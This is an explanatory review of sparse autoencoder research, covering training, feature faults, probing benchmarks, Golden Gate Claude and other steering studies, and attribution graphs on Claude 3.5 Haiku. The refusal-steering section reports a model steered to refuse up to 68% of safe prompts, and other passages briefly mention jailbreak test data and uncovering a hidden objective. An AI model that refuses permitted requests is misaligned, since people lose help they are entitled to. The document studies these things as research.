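# Practical successes of sparse autoencoder features, and how clean the features had to be

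## Sparse autoencoders and the results their defenders answer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. One feature might be active on Arabic text, another on citations in scientific papers. Starting in 2023, SAEs became one of the most popular tools of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

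In early 2025 three research groups compared SAE features with simpler methods on tasks with a measurable outcome, and the simpler methods mostly did better. Defenders of SAEs respond with cases where features helped change a model's output, trace its computation, uncover a hidden objective, or suggest hypotheses about a dataset. Much of the disagreement is about how good a feature has to be before it is useful, which depends on how an SAE works and where it goes wrong.

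### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for every token. Each position in the list is, loosely speaking, a neuron. A concept here is a property that a person can state in words and that a text has or lacks. The obvious way to find out which concepts a model represents would be to check, for each neuron, which texts raise its value.

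Interpreting neurons one at a time doesn't work well because a typical neuron responds to many concepts at once, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*. The usual explanation is that a model stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations, not as a single neuron. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. By letting the directions overlap slightly, a model can represent many more concepts than it has neurons. This is called superposition. Each neuron then contributes to many directions, so an observer can learn little from its value alone.

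### Encoder, sparsity, decoder

An SAE tries to recover the separate directions. It rests on the idea that a whole body of text may touch on a vast number of concepts while any one passage contains only a few. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ of $D$ numbers into $M$ feature values $z$, where $M$ is usually much larger than $D$. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those values:

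$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

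The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of all the feature values, and a larger $\lambda$ pushes more of them to zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the others to zero.

Suppose an SAE has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, zero offsets, and an encoder that scores each feature by its dot product with the activation. For the activation $x = (3, 4)$, the scores are 3, 4 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. TopK with $K = 1$ keeps the third feature, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, a perfect reconstruction. The first two features together could also reconstruct $x$, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ their L1 penalty would be $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$, compared with 0.5 for the third feature alone.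 If the activation is $(2, 4)$ instead, the third feature still has the highest score, 4.4, but the decoder returns $(2.64, 3.52)$, with a squared error of 0.64. An analysis that uses only the features misses any information in the difference between the activation and its reconstruction.

Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for reconstructing its input accurately from a few active features. The loss doesn't measure whether those features match concepts a person would recognise, so that has to be tested empirically.

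### How features get their labels

Training yields thousands or millions of features identified only by number. These are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers use a language model to label them. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, researchers give the model some texts on which a feature has a high value and others on which it has a low value, and the model writes a short description of what the high-value texts share. To test this label, a language model marks which other texts contain the concept, and the researchers measure how well the marks agree with the feature's actual values.

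The choice of examples matters. In a 2025 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) drew examples from every band of activation strength and from texts on which the feature was inactive. They also warned against a plain average of label scores. An SAE could get an excellent average from thousands of rare, easily described features, even if a handful of constantly active, unreadable ones accounted for most of the reconstruction. Weighting each score by how often the feature is active prevents this.

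A label can also be wrong when the feature works well. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified Italian items with an AUC of 0.989 but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

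### Known faults

Some faults lie in the features themselves. The mildest is splitting, where one concept is spread over several features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs using a question with a definite answer: which letter a word begins with. One SAE had two features for "starts with L", one active on the lower-case letter and the other on the capital. Splitting like this does little harm if an investigator finds both features.

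Absorption is worse because it is hard to see. In another SAE, the same researchers found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A second feature, active on variants of "short", signalled the first letter instead, because its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". Switching off this second feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but it made no significant difference if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component.

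The numerical example above shows why this happens. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so one feature can carry both pieces of information. Using one feature instead of two makes the activations sparser and the reconstruction no less accurate. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one concept could occur only alongside another, the feature for the broader concept stopped activating whenever the narrower concept was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, so adding features does not by itself fix the problem.

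Features can miss true cases for reasons other than absorption. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the phrase in French.

A concept may also have no feature of its own. The closest documented example is harmful intent in a user's request. Smith and colleagues found no adequate single feature for it in the original SAEs, but they found a usable direction at once with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations to detect one chosen concept). They left open whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept or the model does not represent harmful intent as one basic concept.

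Finally, reconstruction error removed some of the relevant information. On the same task, the DeepMind team trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. On unfamiliar data, the second probe's AUROC was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with an SAE that the team had trained further on chat data.

A clean feature is active when, and only when, one nameable concept is present, so it has no false alarms and no misses. Whether a feature is clean depends on which concept it is compared with. A feature for lower-case "l" could be clean for that letter form and still miss half the cases of "starts with L". In practice, there is also a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features tended to have first-letter features with few false alarms but many misses, while SAEs with many active features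 tended to have the reverse problem.

A rough lead is a feature that points an investigator to something they then check without relying on the feature. For example, while preparing their test, Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, and one of the best seemed to be a feature for question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The feature would have been just as useful if it had missed a third of all question marks.

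### The negative results of early 2025

Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that if SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier built on a few of them would be more robust than an ordinary probe when training data are scarce or messy. Nobody expected SAEs to beat an ordinary probe when data are plentiful, because SAEs discard information. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another, and ran them mainly on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations.

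To measure practical value, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the SAE classifiers, and compared the results on unseen test data. In normal conditions, they chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE classifiers also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced. Validation data would mislead when training data was mislabelled or the kind of text shifted, so in those cases the researchers compared an SAE classifier directly with logistic regression. The SAE classifier did worse on average. Overall, the SAE classifiers beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets.

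One apparent success was largely due to an unequal comparison. The SAE classifier's win rate rose to 19.6% when it could use features from every token instead of only the last, but dropped to 8.7% once the baseline had an equivalent way of combining tokens.

The features did better at exposing flaws in datasets. One was active on ungrammatical sentences labelled grammatical in a well-known grammar dataset, and a vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. Another revealed that the machine-written texts in one dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human-written ones in a space. Ordinary logistic regression could also uncover both problems, though the single grammar feature was more accurate than the baseline on the mislabelled sentences. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, signed by the two lead researchers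 as Subhash and Josh, adds that existing SAE tools made the search considerably easier.

A commenter on that post objected that even an ideal SAE might lose this comparison. If a concept such as logical entailment is a blend of many smaller concepts, or if the model doesn't represent it directly at the chosen layer, a classifier limited to a few features will perform poorly, while an ordinary probe can combine hundreds of weak signals. Someone who replied agreed that the results matter little to anyone who only wants to discover features, but argued that a tool is much less useful for practical work if it captures the model's concepts and not the ones people need. Both points seem right. The test tells us little about whether SAEs find what is in a model, but it is good evidence that they are a bad first choice for detecting something specified beforehand.

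*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested single SAE features under conditions that favored them. Its 500 concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, including hard cases that used a related word in a different sense. The researchers then compared methods at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

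| Method | Mean AUROC over 500 concepts |
|---|---|
| Difference between the average activations of the two classes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |

The gap between the two SAE rows is the most informative thing here. Choosing the feature by its performance on labelled examples, and ignoring its label, recovered most of the lost ground. So a large part of the failure lay in the labels, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge: automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. But the better figure is not much to celebrate. It needs the same labelled examples that would train a probe, and it barely exceeds counting words. (*AxBench* also ranked SAEs well below prompting at steering, a finding that *Steering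 LLMs?* (2026) disputes.)

Google DeepMind's test was closest to a real safety task. Smith and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including requests that used jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. They trained classifiers on some kinds of jailbreak and tested them on others, using different source datasets for each. They also added innocent requests that looked harmful, such as one to count the words in an alarming text. They too expected a classifier built on a few features to do better on the unfamiliar cases.

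Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect throughout, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar set, and single features did worse. Classifiers on about 20 features matched the probe on familiar data but fell behind on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE may have contributed to the probe's success, though, because the team had already used its features to clean the data. Without that cleaning, the probe might have learned the question-mark shortcut and others like it.

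Based on its own results and those of Kantamneni, Wu and others, the team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling model behaviour, but no longer thought they would transform the field.

### What 2026 has added

These results are more than a year old and come from SAEs on open models of at most nine billion parameters. Newer designs could in principle do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published up to December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in performance that was not statistically significant.

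*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, and found that two of its measures failed badly. At some settings their scores fell as an SAE received more training, and one of them ranked an artificial, perfect SAE below 11 of 35 ordinary ones. The most reliable measure was the one built on Kantamneni's 113 tasks, although even that had trouble separating close variants of a design. This is awkward for the defenders because the best-known negative result rests on the soundest test available, while reported improvements in SAE design often rest on weaker ones.

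Chanin also cites two more serious findings. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start. Korznikov and colleagues reported that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on several common tests, including automatic labelling. If so, a convincing label is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model itself computes.

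Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and argue that much of the disagreement comes from conflating four claims: that an SAE recovers the true underlying structure, that a label correctly predicts when a feature is active, that an explanation identifies what the model computes, and that a feature improves results on a task. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable set of fine-grained features would help with discovery or with many different questions.

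Peng and colleagues likewise defend SAEs as tools for finding concepts that nobody had specified in advance. That would explain why the tests of 2025 went badly, but the features still split, absorb one another, miss cases and carry misleading labels.

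## Steering with one feature, from Golden Gate Claude to later tests

Steering means changing a model's output by adding to an internal activation, or fixing it at a chosen value, while the model runs. The most famous example with an SAE feature is Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot Anthropic released in May 2024 that brought nearly every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge. Later tests used steering for more practical purposes, such as reducing bias or making models refuse dangerous requests, with much more mixed results.

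### The bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model at the time. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, although roughly 65% of them never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. The researchers did not give the SAEs a list of concepts to learn. The texts that most strongly activated feature 31,164,353 mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers presented this feature and three others as easy to interpret, but warned that the four were not representative.

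As a check that the feature was specific to the bridge, another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 of the feature's activations by how well the text matched the description. Opus rated all the strong activations as highly consistent with the description. Weak activations matched less closely and included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

Testing whether a feature responds to every mention of its concept is harder, and Templeton and colleagues said they had trouble measuring this rigorously. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text. The feature's strong activations are a very good sign that the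 text is about the bridge, but its weak activations mean it is not strictly clean.

### Fixing the feature at a high value

The intervention uses the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation $x$. Templeton and colleagues changed the value of one feature, $z_j$, to a constant $c$, which they call clamping. They left every other feature value alone and added back the reconstruction error, so that the model kept the information the SAE had missed:

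$$x' = W_{dec}\,z' + b_{dec} + (x - \hat{x}), \qquad z'_j = c, \quad z'_i = z_i \text{ for } i \neq j$$

Everything except feature $j$ cancels out, which leaves

$$x' = x + (c - z_j)\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. The later layers then run on $x'$ as usual. The researchers did this at every token, in the user's message as well as the reply.

Suppose the bridge feature's highest value in the SAE's training data was 2, and $c$ is ten times that, or 20. At a token in a pasta recipe, where the feature is inactive, the intervention adds $20\,w_j$. At a token that names the bridge, where the feature's value is 2, it adds $18\,w_j$. In both cases, the later layers receive a far stronger bridge signal than any ordinary text would produce.

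With the feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interesting results usually required values outside the normal range. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related features at once, while they changed only one. Much more extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, typically made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated.

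Anthropic then let the public talk to a steered version for 24 hours. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

This is good evidence that the feature has a causal effect matching its label, because the researchers based the label only on texts where the feature was active, then tested the feature on texts where it was inactive. They got a similar result from a feature that was active on errors in code but not on typing errors in English. When they clamped it to a high value on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to a negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the fault.

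A user can also get a chatbot to talk about a bridge by telling it to, so the demonstration doesn't show that clamping a feature is the best way to make a model do something useful. Anthropic stressed that it had given the model no such instruction, which matters for understanding the model's internals but doesn't make the method more practical.

Templeton and colleagues compared features with another way of steering on seven examples where a feature had worked. For each example, they built a direction from one or two texts with the concept and one or two without. These directions worked about as well as the features in two cases and failed in five. But the researchers had selected cases where features succeeded, tuned the other directions by hand and used very little data to build them. They acknowledged that other methods might match or beat features when more examples are available.

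### Bias and refusal

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the same model more systematically. The researchers steered with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured both bias and general ability. Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but outside that range the score fell sharply for all 29 features. The study follows the earlier paper's method, and if it also uses the same units for strength, the Golden Gate setting of 10 was well outside the usable range.

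Some effects matched the labels. Raising a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced measured age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. Others were harder to predict. Raising a feature active on discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. The anti-abortion feature didn't appear to be active on texts about immigration, so someone who read only its activating texts would not have expected this effect.

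Anthropic concluded that a feature's effect on the output need not match the contexts that activate it. These figures are noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. In a limited comparison, they found that prompting had about the same mix of intended and unintended effects as steering.

Refusal is a more demanding test because a developer wants a model to refuse dangerous requests and still answer everything else. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) asked Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. They found fewer than 100 candidate features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates to high values and measured refusals on a sample of 250 other prompts. They chose feature 22373 because it had the strongest and most consistent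 effect, so they didn't need a label for it.

| Measure | No steering | Safety instruction in the prompt | Feature clamped to 10 | Feature clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success rate of attacks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
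| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse far more of the unsafe single prompts than a written instruction did. But at the stronger setting, the model also refused two thirds of the safe prompts, and its mathematics score fell by more than half. It never refused a benchmark question, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost ability.

The instruction had hardly any effect on ability and worked slightly better than steering against attacks spread over several turns. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the model refused 55.2% of the time with the instruction and 45.6% with the stronger steering. Still, few developers would accept the drop in general ability that steering caused. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the features behind refusal may be more entangled with the rest of the model's abilities than researchers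 had assumed.

### Steering against prompting and finetuning

*AxBench*, whose detection results appear in the previous section, also tested steering more broadly, on 500 concepts. Wu and colleagues gave the model ordinary instructions and steered its answers towards an unrelated concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that included the concept but ignored the instruction would score zero.

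The researchers tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half. Averaged over two layers in each of two models, prompting scored 0.894. The finetuning methods, which change the model through further training, scored between 0.615 and 0.741. Adding the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept scored 0.239, and adding the direction of an SAE feature scored 0.165.

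Wu and colleagues found that choosing SAE features with labelled examples, which had greatly improved detection, slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157. Linear probes were good detectors but scored only 0.098 at steering, so a direction that works well for detecting a concept may work poorly for making a model produce it.

*AxBench* added a feature's direction at a chosen strength, whereas Anthropic had clamped the feature. An open reproduction of Golden Gate Claude tried both methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to steer it toward the Eiffel Tower. It used a single feature from a middle layer. The texts that activated this feature most strongly were all clearly about the tower.

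Finding a good strength was difficult. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower only at the higher strength. The best strength overall was about twice the feature's highest recorded value, whereas ten times had worked for Claude.

The steered model scored 0.44, while the model given a simple instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67, on a scale like that of *AxBench* but with a different judge. More answers mentioned the tower with clamping than with adding, and they were no less fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once was only marginally better than steering one. This test covered one concept in one model, so it doesn't show which technique is better in general. But it suggests that a famous landmark and a feature with an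 obvious label are not enough to reproduce Anthropic's result.

### Choosing features by their effect

The main reply to *AxBench* is that it steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make certain words more likely in the reply. They compare a feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary and list the 20 tokens the feature should promote most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list.

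The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and find the token from the list that now ranks highest among the possible next tokens. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

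A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes an expected token almost certain to come next. The calculation needs one steered run and no labelled examples.

One feature had an input score of 0.82 because it was active on the word "primary". Its output score was close to zero, and strong steering with it produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Across the features that Arad and colleagues sampled from two Gemma models, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, but few features had both.

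They then repeated the *AxBench* test on the larger model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE features, as run by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
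| SAE features, as run by Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with a high output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered result with the original *AxBench* figures. Their own unfiltered run scored much higher than those figures, possibly because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was unstable. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with that run.

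The comparison with other methods also favours the filtered features, because their score is averaged only over concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods had to handle every concept. The filter doesn't help a user whose concept has no suitable output feature. Even so, the results support the central claim that *AxBench* included many features that could barely steer, and that a test that requires little compute can identify many of them in advance. Prompting still worked about twice as well as the filtered features.

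*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* studied many trained SAEs and also found only a weak relationship between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered. The rank correlation was about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The paper proposes choosing features by how much they change the model's distribution over next tokens, which improved steering by 52.5% over Arad's output score on three models. Among the features selected this way, the correlation between interpretability and steering disappeared.

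*Steering LLMs?* gives labels a larger role, using supervision both to choose features and to label them. Its features came close to LoRA on *AxBench*. Even when the method used only its interpretability-based parts, the features it chose had a surprisingly strong causal link to their labels, so better labels may still help people find good steering features. But SAEs were attractive partly because they didn't need supervision, and LoRA itself did much worse than prompting in the original test.

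### Concepts, functions and changing effects

An output score from one neutral sentence can't show whether a feature will have the same effect in other contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* by removing the same feature in many contexts and recording how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If the changes pointed in nearly the same direction every time, the feature had one stable effect.

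They compared two kinds of feature in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAE designs. Value-like features carry knowledge, such as the country a city belongs to. Pointer-like features support an operation on the prompt's contents, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. A feature that helps with copying should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so we have little reason to expect it to have a fixed effect on the output.

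The model clearly relied on the pointer-like features. In one task, it had to give the label that the prompt assigned to a pair of words. Removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similar sets of other features left it at 93.6% on average. But a single stable direction appeared in only 3 of 239 cases, counting a feature once for each task in which it was selected.

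Stable directions were also rare among value-like features, which were expected to do better. Hoang and colleagues found them in 5 of 7,715 features for one SAE design, 14 of 1,167 for another and 6 of 1,750 for the third. More of the value-like features, between 14% and 36% depending on the design, had effects that followed a simpler pattern, usually spread over several directions. For example, removing a feature for France might make other countries more likely in one sentence and other languages more likely in another.

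This test is stricter than Golden Gate Claude's, because a chatbot can keep mentioning the bridge without the same next token becoming more likely at every step. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their natural strength, while a push of ten times the maximum, like the one used for Golden Gate Claude, might overwhelm differences between contexts. Their result comes from one layer of a small model, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to pick a feature by its label and use it as a reliable control.

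### Clean inputs or reliable outputs

The clamping formula, $x' = x + (c - z_j)\,w_j$, helps explain why a clean response to inputs matters so little for steering. In the added vector $(c - z_j)\,w_j$, only $z_j$ depends on whether the feature activates on its concept. When $c$ is ten times the highest value of $z_j$ in the training data, $z_j$ can change the size of that vector by only about a tenth. A bridge feature that never activated on mentions of the bridge would therefore steer almost as well. The additive method in *AxBench* doesn't use $z_j$ at all, so the result depends on the direction $w_j$ and on what the later layers do with it.

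The feature's response to inputs matters earlier, when researchers are looking for a candidate. Rough evidence is enough at that stage, because they then test the candidate by steering with it. O'Brien and colleagues used a single refusal to get a shortlist of features, then tested them on other prompts.

Their results also show that practical steering needs an effect that is narrow as well as reliable. Steering with feature 22373 increased refusals across many kinds of harmful request, but it also made the model worse at mathematics. The evidence for the Golden Gate feature is a set of striking conversations, which give little information about what else the intervention changed.

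Suppressing a concept by setting $c = 0$ gives $x' = x - z_j\,w_j$, which removes only what the feature has detected. If the feature misses a case, nothing changes. The "starts with S" feature that was inactive on "short" would fail this way. Clamping to a negative value avoids the problem by pushing against the concept everywhere, but this includes texts where the concept was never present, which brings back the risk of side effects.

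## Tracing a model's computation with attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show which features were active on one prompt, how they influenced each other, and how they led to the next token. The aim is to describe what the model did on its own, whereas steering shows what happens when researchers force a feature to a chosen value. Anthropic introduced the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how it works and measures its accuracy. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time.

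Among other cases, they studied how Haiku finds a rhyme and how it adds two numbers. Peng and colleagues cite both cases in defending SAEs as tools for discovery.

### Building a graph

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read.

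An SAE describes what the model represents at one point and leaves out how the model got there. A transcoder instead takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output, using sparse features in between. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature values $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

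$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as with an SAE. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can hide real computation, because the graph from the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer.

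The researchers then replace every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction, which gives a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, and add that difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine where each token gets information from, and the numbers the model divides by to keep its activations in a normal range.

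The error terms guarantee that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

Freezing these parts makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to a target feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

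where $A_{s \to t}$ is the influence and $h_t$ is the target's value before the threshold. The sum also includes contributions from the prompt's tokens and from the error terms. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.6 from a "state" feature and 0.4 from an error term. Its total is 3, so "Dallas" accounts for two thirds of it and 13% has no explanation.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. To find the important ones, the researchers ignore whether each connection is positive or negative, express each input to a node as a share of the node's total input, and multiply the shares along every path to the output. If "Dallas" supplies two thirds of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half of the input to a "say Austin" feature, then "Dallas" supplies a third of the input to "say Austin" by that path. Removing the least influential nodes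 typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

The researchers label and group the remaining features by hand. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then combine features with similar roles into groups called supernodes. To test the graph, they change the activations of a group in the original model, often by reversing their sign. If the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts, the researchers have evidence that the original model uses the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

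### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues tested the uncorrected replacement model on a small 18-layer language model. With the small model's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that obvious tokens wouldn't inflate the score. The Haiku transcoder was less accurate, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

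An attribution graph describes the corrected replacement model, so the researchers also tested whether it predicts what happens in the original model. For pairs of features, they compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with the effect of switching off the first in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over more layers, so a short path in a graph is better evidence of the original model's computation than a long one.

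Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. They add that even their successful cases explain only a small fraction of what the model did. They present the published cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, which is a reasonable use of selected examples. The method will probably fail for someone who needs to explain one particular output.

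### Planning a rhyme

In the rhyme case, Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with the first line and make sense in the second. Haiku could have improvised, writing most of the line before choosing a suitable rhyme, or planned, choosing the ending first and writing a line that led up to it. Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that it improvised.

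The graph for "rabbit" suggested that Haiku had planned the rhyme. Features active on "it", at the end of the first line, activated features for that rhyme. The rhyme features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature they had found in another poem. They repeated the intervention at each token in turn, and it affected the last word only when they applied it at the newline.

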